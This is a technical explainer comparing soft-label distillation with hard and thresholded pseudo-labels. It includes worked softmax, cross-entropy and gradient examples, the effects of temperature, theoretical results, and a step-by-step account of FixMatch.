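# Training models on other models' predictions: soft labels compared with hard pseudo-labels

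## What does it mean to train one model on another's outputs?

Most machine-learning models learn from examples that people have labelled, such as a photograph of a cat with the word "cat" attached. A model can also learn from another model's labels. This is useful because human labels are expensive, while unlabelled photographs and text are plentiful. A large model may also be too slow for a phone, and a small one trained to reproduce its predictions may do nearly as well. For some tasks, such as judging a million lines of complicated code, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) expect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that people will not be able to give reliable labels.

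Given a photograph, a model assigns a probability to every answer on its list. Whoever trains a second model on these predictions can use the full set of probabilities, called a soft label, or only a single answer, called a hard label. Experiments have produced conflicting results about which is the better training target, partly because they do not always compare the same two things.

### From scores to a loss

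A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. Take one with three classes, cat, dog and car. For each photograph its last layer computes one number per class, the logit, which is a raw score that may be negative and has no upper limit. Suppose the logits for one photograph are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for car. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

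pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, and the sum runs over all the classes. The three exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 0.368, which add up to 10.475. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about (0.705, 0.259, 0.035). The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three would not change them. In this example, cat's logit is 1 higher than dog's, which makes cat about 2.72 times as probable as dog, and the same ratio holds for any two classes whose logits differ by 1.

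Training also needs a measure of how badly a model's probabilities fit the target. The usual one is cross-entropy. For a target distribution q and a model's distribution p it is

H(q, p) = −Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ

and training adjusts the model's weights to make it smaller. A human label fits this formula too. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, describe such a label as a degenerate distribution, with all of its probability on one class and none on the others; the common name is "one-hot". The sum then shrinks to a single term, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled class. To train on another model's prediction, one puts that model's probabilities in the place of q and changes nothing else. The model that supplies q is the teacher and the model that p belongs to is the student.

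Cross-entropy is closely related to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ), which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the target, which measures how spread out the target is. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that the entropy of a fixed teacher does not depend on the student, so minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising KL divergence. Suppose the student currently gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for the photograph and the teacher gives (0.705, 0.259, 0.035). With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy is 0.858, of which 0.714 is the teacher's entropy and 0.144 is the KL divergence, the only part that training can remove.

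KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping student and teacher raises it from 0.144 to 0.219 for the same pair of distributions, mostly because the student puts 0.2 on "car", where the teacher puts almost nothing. Song and Zheng explain that the forward version, KL(teacher‖student), gives most weight to answers to which the teacher assigns high probability, while the reverse version penalises the student for placing probability where the teacher has little. Both versions would lead the student to the same predictions unless it is too small to copy the teacher exactly.

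### Soft, argmax, sampled and thresholded labels

The teacher's prediction for the photograph can become a training target in four ways.

The soft label is the whole vector, (0.705, 0.259, 0.035).

The argmax label is the most probable class, here "cat", written as (1, 0, 0). *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) used such labels, treating the network's own top class as if it were the true label.

A sampled label is also a single class, but it is drawn at random according to the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher labelled the photograph a thousand times, about 705 of the labels would be "cat", 259 "dog" and 35 "car". Averaged over many draws, the loss on sampled labels equals the loss on the soft label, as Kim and Rush note for whole sentences. Sampled labels are therefore a noisy version of the soft label, whereas the argmax label is "cat" every time and discards the teacher's 0.259 probability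 for "dog".

A thresholded label is one that the trainer keeps only if the teacher is confident enough. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) uses the argmax label when the largest probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise leaves the example out of the loss. The threshold was 0.95 on every dataset but one. The photograph's largest probability is 0.705, so it would be left out. To pass, its cat logit would have to be about 4.1 instead of 2, with the other two unchanged. An example left out early in self-training may be included later, because the labelling model changes as it learns.

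The choice of label changes what each training step does. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a student logit is the student's probability minus the target's, and training moves the logit in the opposite direction. For the student at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the soft label gives gradients of −0.205 for cat, 0.041 for dog and 0.165 for car, so training raises the cat logit, lowers the car logit and barely changes the dog logit. The argmax label gives gradients of −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so training lowers dog more than car, although the teacher rated dog the more likely of the two. The soft-label gradient reaches zero once the student matches the teacher's probabilities, but the argmax gradient never quite does, because softmax cannot produce a probability of exactly 1 from finite logits.

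### Two traditions

This practice draws on two lines of research, model compression and self-training. In model compression, Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) trained small, fast models to replace large ensembles, which are groups of models that predict jointly, with devices such as hearing aids in mind. Ba and Caruana, in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, later described the method as running unlabelled data through the large model, collecting its scores and training the small model on those scores, without the original labels. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed the idea into a method they called distillation, which divides the logits by a temperature to soften the targets. Self-training, which is decades old, is for cases with a few human labels, a great deal of unlabelled data and no better model to label it. The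 model labels the unlabelled data itself and trains on the result. Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision*, cover both lines with one definition, in which a pseudo-label is a vector of class probabilities that comes from a model's prediction instead of from the original dataset.

By that definition, a pseudo-label may be soft or one-hot. Sohn and colleagues use "pseudo-labeling" more narrowly, only for predictions converted to hard labels. The broad sense is more convenient for comparing methods because it covers both kinds of label.

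### Who labels, in what form, and with what else

Methods of this kind differ in three ways that can vary independently. The first is which model supplies the labels. In distillation, a stronger model does. In *Deep Mutual Learning* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2017), two or more untrained peer networks learn together, each training to match the others' probabilities. Burns and colleagues train a strong model on a weak model's labels. In self-training, the labels come from the model itself or an earlier copy of it.

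A student can train on another model's outputs as soft or hard labels, with or without true labels, meaning labels from people or from some reliable check. Part of the student's loss penalizes copying the supplier's mistakes only if the student also trains on true labels.

| Method | Supplier of the labels | Usual form | True labels for the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | A larger model or an ensemble | Soft | Optional, often added where known |
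| Mutual learning | A peer, learning at the same time | Soft | Yes, for every example |
| Pseudo-labelling | The model itself | Argmax, often thresholded | Yes, for a small part of the data |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker model | Soft in text classification, argmax in chess | None |

The third column lists common practice, and many methods depart from it. MixMatch, one of the self-training methods that Kage and colleagues review, trains on an average of the model's own predictions for several altered copies of an image. The average is sharpened but still soft. In the last row, the chess labels come from sampling the weak model at temperature 0, which means taking its most probable output at each step. "None" in that row needs a qualification, because Burns and colleagues first trained the weak model on true labels, so human knowledge still reaches the student indirectly.

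A model can also learn from both another model's labels and its own predictions. When training a strong model on a weak model's labels, Burns and colleagues tried adding a loss term that strengthens the strong model's confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradict the weak labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes this term with a threshold t. On a yes-or-no question, the strong model's probability becomes 1 if it exceeds t and 0 otherwise. This threshold rounds every prediction and discards none, whereas the 0.95 threshold in FixMatch discards less confident predictions.

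### The same terms in a language model

A language model is a classifier with many classes, one for each token in its vocabulary. Tokens are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a logit for every token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Kim and Rush used a vocabulary of 50,000 words for translation between English and German. If the vocabulary held only "cat", "dog" and "car", and the text so far were "The animal asleep on the sofa is a", the logits might again be 2, 1 and −1, and the soft, argmax and sampled labels would be the same as for the photograph. The model then moves one token along and predicts again. The loss for a sentence is the sum of the losses at its positions.

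The label can also cover a whole text. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A soft label over sentences would need one entry for every sentence the model could write, and the number of such sentences grows exponentially with length. Kim and Rush therefore replaced that distribution with a single sentence, the best one found by searching through the teacher's most promising partial translations. According to *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for machine translation, matching the teacher's probabilities word by word is called "soft distillation", and training on sentences that the teacher wrote is called "hard distillation".

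A hard label discards much more when the output is a whole sentence. The teacher gives the label "cat" a probability of 0.705, but a sentence of twenty tokens, each with that probability, has a probability below 0.001. In Kim and Rush's German–English experiments, a simple search found a single sentence that held, on average, 1.3% of the teacher's probability. They had expected one output to hold a large share, but training on a single output still worked well in practice.

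Unlike an image classifier, a language model bases each prediction on the text before it, so training one also requires choosing whether a person, the teacher or the student itself writes that text. Song and Zheng treat this choice as separate from whether the labels are soft or hard, since a teacher can give a soft label at any position in anyone's text.

### Two meanings of "hard label"

Papers use "hard label" or "hard target" to mean either the true label from the dataset or the teacher's top answer. If the teacher classifies a photograph of a dog as a cat, the hard label is "dog" in the first sense and "cat" in the second.

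Hinton and colleagues use "hard targets" in the first sense, to mean the dataset's labels. They trained a speech-recognition network on 3% of its usual data. With hard targets, it classified 44.5% of test frames (short slices of sound) correctly. With soft targets from a model trained on all the data, it reached 57.0%, close to the 58.9% it achieved when trained on the full dataset. Only the soft-target run had a teacher, so the comparison doesn't show how much soft targets improve on the teacher's argmax labels. The soft targets carried information from the other 97% of the data, and the argmax labels would have carried some of it too. Those labels would also have differed from the dataset's, since the network trained on all the data agreed with the dataset on only 63.4% of its training frames.

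The second meaning appears in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020), where "hard-label distillation" means training on the teacher's argmax label. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, students of the same design reached 83.0% accuracy with hard labels and 81.8% with soft ones, which was also the figure without a teacher. Even here, it is unclear whether the distilled students also trained on true labels, because the paper's equations include them in both losses but its results table marks both runs as having none. *One Student Knows All Experts Know* (2022) compared the two kinds of label on ImageNet with other models and found almost no difference, with 75.7% for soft labels and 75.4% for the teacher's argmax.

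"Hard" means different things in the speech and image results, so the 12.5-point advantage for soft labels in speech is not directly comparable to their 1.2-point disadvantage in images. The speech result mostly measures the benefit of having a teacher at all. Only the two ImageNet results bear on whether a teacher's full probabilities are more useful than its top answer, and those results conflict.

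## What does a soft target teach that a hard label does not?

Soft and hard labels go into the same loss, so anything extra the student learns from a soft label must come through the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each logit.

### The gradient under each label

Call the student's logits zᵢ. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Because the target probabilities qᵢ add up to 1, the cross-entropy becomes

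H(q, p) = −Σᵢ qᵢ zᵢ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of the first term with respect to one logit zₖ is −qₖ. The derivative of the second is exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is pₖ. Together they give

∂H/∂zₖ = pₖ − qₖ

This is the rule stated earlier, the student's probability minus the target's.

Under a hard label, qₖ is zero for every class but one, so the gradient for every other class is pₖ, the student's own probability. The label adds no information about which wrong answers are nearly right.

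Even after the student has matched the teacher's probabilities of 0.705 for cat, 0.259 for dog and 0.035 for car, the argmax label still gives logit gradients of −0.295, 0.259 and 0.035. Training therefore keeps raising the cat logit, and it pushes down the logit for dog, the teacher's second choice, about seven times as hard as the logit for car.

### Temperature

A very confident teacher produces soft labels that are almost hard. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 to which a network assigns a one in a million probability of being a 3 and a one in a billion probability of being a 7. For another 2 it might be the other way round. These ratios show which digits each 2 resembles, but probabilities this small have almost no effect on the gradient.

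Their remedy is to divide all the logits by a temperature T before the softmax, for both teacher and student, and to return the student to T = 1 after training. At T = 20, the target for the handwritten 2 makes "3" half as probable as "2", and "7" about a third as probable as "2". In the photograph example, T = 2 turns the teacher's logits of 2, 1 and −1 into 1, 0.5 and −0.5, and its probabilities into about (0.547, 0.331, 0.122). A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the top class. At T = 0.5 the probabilities are about (0.879, 0.119, 0.002), and as T approaches zero they approach the argmax label.

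Raising the temperature also shrinks the gradient. Dividing the logits by T makes the gradient (pₖ − qₖ)/T, with both probabilities computed at temperature T. A higher temperature also flattens both distributions, which shrinks the difference pₖ − qₖ by roughly another factor of T. The gradient therefore falls roughly as 1/T², and Hinton and colleagues multiply the soft-label loss by T² to compensate. Without this factor, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the soft labels and any true labels in the loss.

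At high temperatures the method turns into something simpler. When T is large, exp(zₖ/T) is close to 1 + zₖ/T. Suppose that there are N classes and that the student's logits zₖ and the teacher's logits vₖ both average zero. The student's probability for class k is then about (1 + zₖ/T)/N, the teacher's is about (1 + vₖ/T)/N, and the gradient is

∂H/∂zₖ ≈ (zₖ − vₖ) / (N T²)

Apart from the constant, this is the gradient of the squared difference ½(zₖ − vₖ)². In this limit the student learns to match the teacher's logits directly, as Caruana and his collaborators' students did before the method was called distillation.

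The following gradients are for the student at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), multiplied by T² where there is a temperature:

| Target | Target probabilities | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax label | (1, 0, 0) | −0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Soft, T = 1 | (0.705, 0.259, 0.035) | −0.205 | 0.041 | 0.165 |
| Soft, T = 2 | (0.547, 0.331, 0.122) | −0.262 | −0.019 | 0.282 |
| Soft, high-T limit | Nearly equal | −0.286 | −0.123 | 0.409 |

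As the temperature rises, the largest correction moves from cat to car, the class with the teacher's lowest logit. The correction for dog also changes sign, because the student gives dog slightly too much probability but its logit for dog is too low compared with the student's average logit.

Matching the teacher's lowest logits may not help the student. Hinton and colleagues point out that the teacher's training hardly constrains these logits, so they may be mostly noise, though they may also hold useful knowledge. In their tests on handwritten digits, the best temperature depended on the student's size. With at least 300 units in each of two hidden layers, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well. With 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best. Since lower temperatures give the lowest logits less weight, this suggests that a very small student does better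 to ignore them.

### The missing digit

Those tests used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. A large network trained on all of them, with each image shifted by up to two pixels, made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft labels at T = 20, it made 74 errors, even though its training images were not shifted.

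Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still classified 877 of the 1,010 test 3s correctly. Most of its mistakes came from the bias for 3 (a constant added to that class's logit), which was far too low. After they raised this bias by 3.5, the student got 98.6% of the 3s right. They chose 3.5 because it gave the best test results, so the 98.6% is somewhat optimistic, but 87% without any correction is already remarkable. When the training images included only 7s and 8s, the student misclassified 47.3% of test images across all ten digits, or 13.2% after a similar correction.

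Argmax labels could hardly have produced this result, because a good teacher almost never ranks "3" first for an image of another digit. A student trained on those labels would have had almost no examples labeled "3". The student trained on soft targets learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of 2s, 5s and 8s.

*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple case to show how a student can learn about inputs it never sees. For a linear classifier with two classes, a hard label gives only the side of the boundary an example falls on, and many boundaries fit the same labels. The teacher's logit also fixes how far the example is from the boundary. With m input features, the logits for m + 1 independent examples are enough to determine the teacher's weights exactly, and the student then agrees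 with the teacher on every input. There is no such guarantee for deep networks, but soft labels constrain them in the same way.

Soft targets also reduced overfitting in the speech experiment described earlier, where they raised test accuracy from 44.5% to 57.0%. The network had 85 million parameters and chose among 14,000 speech states. It was trained on 3% of about 2,000 hours of speech, or some 20 million examples. With the dataset's labels, it reached 67.3% accuracy on its training data, but Hinton and colleagues had to stop training early because test accuracy then dropped sharply. With soft targets, training accuracy was lower, at 65.4%, and the run converged without early stopping.

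### Labels as samples

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, offer a more formal account of why soft labels help. They treat even a human label as a random draw. If an image is ambiguous, there is some true probability p*(y|x) that image x has label y, and the dataset records one draw. Training ideally minimises the risk, which is the expected loss over all images and all their possible labels:

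R = Eₓ[ Σ_y p*(y|x) · loss(y, x) ]

A training set gives only an estimate of this quantity. Both one-hot labels and the true probabilities estimate it correctly on average. But Menon and colleagues prove that the estimate from the true probabilities never has higher variance, and that it has lower variance unless, for every image, only one label is possible or the student's loss is the same for all possible labels. They also show that lower variance gives a tighter bound on the student's error on new data.

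The same reasoning applies to a teacher's labels. Suppose the teacher gives the photograph probabilities of (0.705, 0.259, 0.035) for cat, dog and car, and the student still predicts (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The student's loss is 0.693 if the label is "cat", 1.204 if it is "dog" and 1.609 if it is "car".

| Label | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Expected gradient (cat, dog, car) |
|---|---|---|---|
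| Soft | 0.858 | 0 | −0.205, 0.041, 0.165 |
| Sampled | 0.858 | 0.265 | −0.205, 0.041, 0.165 |
| Argmax | 0.693 | 0 | −0.500, 0.300, 0.200 |

Averaging several sampled labels reduces their noise. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) proves, for linear regression, that the variance falls as 1/k when the student trains on the average of k teacher responses. The argmax label has no noise, but its expected value is wrong, and repeating the label doesn't correct it. A student that fits this label perfectly is certain that the photograph shows a cat. It still gives the teacher's top answer, so the error matters less for accuracy on this photograph than for the student's probabilities and for what it learns about similar photographs.

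A real teacher's probabilities differ from the true probabilities, p*. Menon and colleagues bound the expected squared gap between the distilled loss and the true risk by the sum of two terms. The first is the variance of the distilled loss divided by the number of examples, so it shrinks with more data. The second depends on how far the teacher's probabilities are from p*, and more student data does not reduce it. A biased teacher can therefore be worth using when examples are scarce but not when they are plentiful.

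The best teacher is therefore not necessarily the most accurate one. Menon and colleagues trained networks of increasing depth on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and used each to teach an eight-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities became worse by both log-loss and calibration error. The 14-layer teacher produced the best student. In a synthetic task with known true probabilities, Menon and colleagues distorted a teacher's probabilities without changing any of its top answers, and the student's accuracy fell.

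On this account, temperature helps because it corrects a teacher's overconfidence. In another CIFAR-100 test, the teacher's probabilities were most accurate at T = 2, close to the T = 3 that produced the best student. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that their results are upper bounds, which may be loose. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) adds that the account does not explain why minimising the distilled risk should improve the student's accuracy.

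Almost every MNIST digit has one clear label, so the variance argument predicts almost no benefit from soft labels, yet they cut the small network's errors by half. The tiny probabilities in those labels must mainly reflect which digits the teacher treats as similar, rather than real doubt about the digit's identity, and that information is useful even when the answer is certain. Menon and colleagues' theory explains why soft labels help with ambiguous data, but it doesn't cover everything a soft label contains.

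The theory also assumes that teacher and student learn from separate examples. A teacher may be far too confident on examples it has already fitted. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) describes cross-fitting, an earlier remedy in which a teacher labels only the examples left out of its own training.

### Why a smaller student may be enough

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks*, Mandal, Lin and Srikant (2025) study how many neurons a student needs. They consider only two classes, so there is just one wrong answer. Their result is not explained by variance or by resemblance between wrong answers.

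Their student has a single hidden layer, and training changes only that layer's weights. Its soft labels come from an idealised teacher, the limit of an infinitely wide network. After every training step, an algorithm called projected gradient descent pulls back any neuron whose weights have moved too far from their random starting values. The difficulty of the task depends on the margin γ, which measures how cleanly the idealised network can separate the two classes. To keep the average training error below ε, it is enough to have a number of neurons of the order of

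- 1/(γ²ε) with soft labels
- (1/γ⁴) · ln(1/ε) with hard labels

With a margin of 0.05 and a target error of 10%, and leaving out constants and logarithms, these come to 4,000 and 160,000 neurons.

The reason is that the gradient from a hard label keeps pushing the logits to grow, so the weights must move far from their starting point. The proof for hard labels allows each neuron to move a distance that grows as 1/γ. A soft label sets a finite target, which the weights can reach near their starting point. Mandal and colleagues argue that the random starting weights already provide good features, which are preserved when the weights stay close to them. With hard labels, the network needs many more neurons so that each one can move less.

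The result compares soft labels with argmax labels more fairly than most experiments do, because it assumes an idealised teacher that classifies every training example correctly, so its argmax labels match the true ones. But both formulas give a sufficient number of neurons without proving that fewer would fail, so hard labels might need far fewer than 160,000. The formulas also concern training error, not error on new data. Mandal and colleagues claim the advantage only for hard tasks, where the margin is no larger than the target error. If the classes are easy to separate and the target is strict, the soft-label bound can be larger than the hard-label bound.

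As predicted, soft labels helped more in their experiments when the network was smaller and the task was harder. They trained tiny networks to tell whether an MNIST digit was greater than 4. With four hidden neurons, accuracy was 88.84% with hard labels and 95.62% with soft labels from a 512-neuron teacher. With eight neurons, the gap was below one point. Removing the easily confused digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 made the task easier and narrowed the four-neuron gap from 6.8 points to 2.8.

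### Would any soft label do?

If part of the benefit comes from giving the student a finite goal, perhaps the teacher is unnecessary. Label smoothing can test this by taking a small share α of the probability from the true label and spreading it evenly over all the classes. With three classes and α = 0.1, "cat" becomes (0.933, 0.033, 0.033). The student's logits no longer need to grow without limit, but the target has no information about which classes are similar.

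*Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (Sugiyama and Uchida, 2025) splits the KL divergence between the true probabilities and a soft label into two parts. The first depends only on the probability given to the hard label's class, and the second only on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Label smoothing with a well-chosen α can remove the first part, but it cannot reduce the second because it always divides the remaining probability equally. If the true probabilities are 0.705 for the hard label's class, 0.259 for dog and 0.035 for car, the best smoothed label is about (0.705, 0.147, 0.147), which leaves a divergence of 0.097.

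Both parts seem useful in practice. *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation* (2021) tested distillation with the gradient for the correct class switched off, so the student learned only how the other classes compared. Its students beat those trained on true labels but did worse than fully distilled ones.

Ojha and colleagues compared soft labels from a real teacher with fake ones on ImageNet. An image classifier trained on its own reached 70.04% accuracy, and one trained with the teacher's soft labels reached 71.10%. With fake soft labels, made by adding random noise to each true label and passing the result through a softmax, the classifier reached 70.49%. The fake labels therefore produced about two-fifths of the teacher's gain in accuracy, even though they contained no information from a teacher.

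Ojha and colleagues trained the real teacher on images with altered colours, and it gave the same answer to an image and its recoloured copy 92.5% of the time. A student trained alone did so 71.3% of the time, and a student distilled from this teacher did so 82.1% of the time, though it had not been trained on recoloured images. The fake teacher's labels raised the rate only slightly above that of the student trained alone. Labels from a real teacher without the colour training also had a much smaller effect, so the distilled student had picked up a property of its particular teacher.

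The amount of data makes a larger difference. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained students on between 2% and 100% of the teacher's training data. With all of CIFAR-100, label smoothing improved accuracy over ordinary training by 0.47 points and distillation improved it by 2.12. With 10% of the data, smoothing added 0.38 points and distillation added 25.46, raising accuracy from about 35% to about 61%. The teacher had also trained on the other 90%, but wherever its top answer matched the true label, an argmax label would have given the student no new information, so the extra knowledge must have come through the rest of the distribution.

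*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for the rival view. They trained more than 4,000 models on images, audio and text. As a control, they replaced the teacher's distribution with equal probabilities for every class and mixed this target with the true label, which amounts to label smoothing. The control frequently produced the largest improvements in accuracy and loss, ahead of the real teacher.

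These findings conflict less than they seem to. In the main experiments of Mason-Williams and colleagues, teacher and student had the same design and training data, so the teacher's predictions contained little that the student could not learn from the labels. The gains in Lanzillotta and colleagues were largest when the teacher had been trained on much more data than the student. Softness alone can explain much of a gain of one or two points when teacher and student are equally matched, but it cannot explain a gain of 25 points or a student's ability to recognise a digit that was missing from its training examples.

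### How closely students copy their teachers

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that a student trained on its teacher's probabilities often fails to match the teacher's predictions. They distilled a group of five networks into one on CIFAR-100, without true labels, and measured how often teacher and student gave the same top answer on test images. With the best of many training recipes, the two agreed on 86% of them. Students taught by a different teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well, which suggests that much of the agreement came from both models being right.

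Students with exactly the same design as their teacher also failed to match it, so size was not the obstacle. A shortage of examples was not the main cause either, because the students disagreed with the teacher even on the images used for distillation. In one test, a student agreed with a teacher of the same design on 79% of its training images after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. The teacher's own weights would have given a perfect match, but training reached them only when Stanton and colleagues started the student's weights more than a third of the way there.

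Imperfect copying is sometimes an advantage. If a student has the same design as its teacher but is more accurate, its predictions must differ from the teacher's. When Stanton and colleagues added artificial images to the training set of such a student, it copied its teacher more closely and became less accurate. When the teacher was a group of three networks, closer copying slightly improved accuracy, because the student had more to gain from a better teacher. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) argues that some systematic departures from the teacher are desirable.

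Later work by Ojha and colleagues also found that distillation added little agreement between student and teacher on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where teachers and independently trained students already agreed at least 75% of the time. The increase was larger on unfamiliar kinds of images. For pictures reduced to their edges, agreement rose from 12% to 30% or more with some methods. Students also inherited weaknesses. Images altered to fool one teacher fooled an independently trained student 44.2% of the time and students distilled from that teacher 48% to 52% of the time.

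Mason-Williams and colleagues found a similar imbalance. Where distillation clearly made a student more like its teacher, agreement often rose more on the inputs the teacher got wrong than on those it got right. This may be partly because two accurate models already agree on most of the inputs that one of them gets right, which leaves little room for agreement to rise there. Even so, a soft label conveys the teacher's mistakes along with its knowledge, and you can't tell from a student's accuracy alone which of them it has learned.

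## How do methods based on thresholded pseudo-labels work?

In distillation, the teacher has usually learned something that the student has not. In self-training, the teacher and student are the same model, and the model learns nothing from a target that equals its current prediction. Successful methods therefore make the target differ from the prediction, and most also discard targets that look unreliable.

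### From Scudder to Lee

Self-training is a form of semi-supervised learning, which uses both labelled and unlabelled data. Sohn and colleagues trace it to a 1965 paper by Scudder on adaptive pattern-recognition machines. In 1995 David Yarowsky used it to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. For "plant", his program started from a few examples where the word clearly meant either a factory or a living thing. It then labelled the other examples it was confident about, retrained on the larger set and repeated the process.

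Lee's *Pseudo-Label* brought the idea to deep networks for images. Its loss has two parts, both of them cross-entropies:

L = L(labelled) + α(t) · L(unlabelled)

Kage and colleagues describe the weight α as starting at zero and rising linearly with training time t to a ceiling, so the network learns from true labels before it relies on its own pseudo-labels. If α is too high, it disturbs the learning from true labels, and if it is too low, the unlabelled images make no difference. Lee's method had no threshold. In *SoftMatch*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023) point out that the method gave every pseudo-label the same weight, as if all were equally likely to be correct.

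Unlabelled images can help only if their distribution reveals something about the classes. Kage and colleagues name two assumptions. The cluster assumption is that images in the same dense region belong to the same class. The low-density assumption is that sparse regions separate the dense ones, so a good decision boundary runs where there are few images. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two interlocking crescents of points, only four of them labelled. Many boundaries fit the four labelled points, but only a boundary through the gap between the crescents keeps each one whole. When classes resemble each other, there may be no such gap, and Gilhuber, Hvingelby and colleagues (2023) note in *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning* that this contradicts what semi-supervised learning assumes.

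### Why the target has to differ from the prediction

The soft-label gradient, pₖ − qₖ, is zero when the student's prediction matches its target. If a model trains on its own soft label for the same, unaltered photograph, qₖ equals pₖ from the start. Training treats the label as a constant, so the gradient is zero for every class and the model learns nothing.

An argmax label still gives a gradient here, as it does for a student that has matched its teacher. If the model assigns the photograph probabilities of (0.705, 0.259, 0.035) for cat, dog and car, subtracting that gradient from the logits changes them to about (0.802, 0.169, 0.029) and lowers the entropy from 0.714 to 0.580. Further steps make the model even more certain of "cat".

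Grandvalet and Bengio had proposed a more direct way to achieve the same end in 2004 by adding the entropy of the model's predictions to the loss. The target then changes with the prediction, and the gradient is −pₖ(log pₖ + H), where H is the entropy. The table compares the options for the same photograph.

| Training signal | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own soft label | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own soft label, sharpened at T = 0.5 | −0.173 | 0.141 | 0.033 |
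| Own argmax label | −0.295 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Entropy minimisation | −0.257 | 0.165 | 0.093 |

According to Kage and colleagues, Lee argued that pseudo-labelling is equivalent to entropy minimisation. Their gradients differ, but both methods shift probability from the other classes to the model's top class. This is useful under the low-density assumption. A model is least certain near its decision boundary, so making it more certain about unlabelled images tends to push the boundary away from them and into regions with few images.

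Hardening a prediction makes the model more confident but adds no information about whether the photograph shows a cat. If the prediction is wrong, the model becomes more confident in a mistake, which is called confirmation bias. One way to create a difference between label and prediction that does add information is to alter the input, a method called consistency regularisation. If the model gives (0.705, 0.259, 0.035) for a photograph and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for a distorted copy, even a soft label from the first gives a useful gradient on the second. The extra information comes from the person who chose the distortions, who knew that tilting a photograph of a cat doesn't change what it shows.

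The target can also come from slightly different weights or from a second network. Mean Teacher, one of the methods Sohn and colleagues compare, produces the target using a running average of the model's recent weights.

### FixMatch, step by step

FixMatch combines hardening with altered inputs. On the smaller datasets, each training step uses 64 labelled images and 448 unlabelled ones. For each unlabelled image, it does the following:

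1. It makes a weakly altered copy by shifting the image by up to 12.5% and, half the time, flipping it left to right.
2. The model labels this copy with its top class, provided that the probability of that class reaches the threshold τ.
3. It makes a strongly altered copy of the same image, with random changes to features such as colour, contrast and angle. It also blanks out a patch.
4. The model trains to predict the pseudo-label from the strongly altered copy.

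Write uᵦ for an unlabelled image, qᵦ for the model's prediction on the weak copy, q̂ᵦ for the argmax label and A(uᵦ) for the strong copy. With M unlabelled images, the unlabelled loss is

ℓᵤ = (1/M) Σᵦ 1[max(qᵦ) ≥ τ] · H(q̂ᵦ, p(y | A(uᵦ)))

The bracketed term is 1 if the image passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. The full loss adds λᵤℓᵤ to the ordinary cross-entropy on the labelled images, with λᵤ = 1 in most experiments. The sum is averaged over all M images, including those that failed. Few images pass early in training, so the unlabelled loss starts small and gains influence as the model grows more confident. Sohn and colleagues found that this made a schedule like Lee's α(t) unnecessary.

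The strong copy matters more than the hard label. With a threshold of 0.95, an image is used only if the model gives its top class a probability of at least 0.95 on the weak copy. Training on that same copy would give the top logit a gradient no larger than 0.05. The distortion makes the strong copy harder to classify, and if the model gives that class a probability of only 0.5 there, the gradient is 0.5, ten times as large.

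Experiments by Sohn and colleagues fit this account. When they used weak alterations instead of strong ones in step 4, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to chance for ten classes. Strong alterations in step 1 made training diverge, presumably because the model could not label such distorted images reliably. When they left the images unaltered in step 1, the model overfitted its own pseudo-labels.

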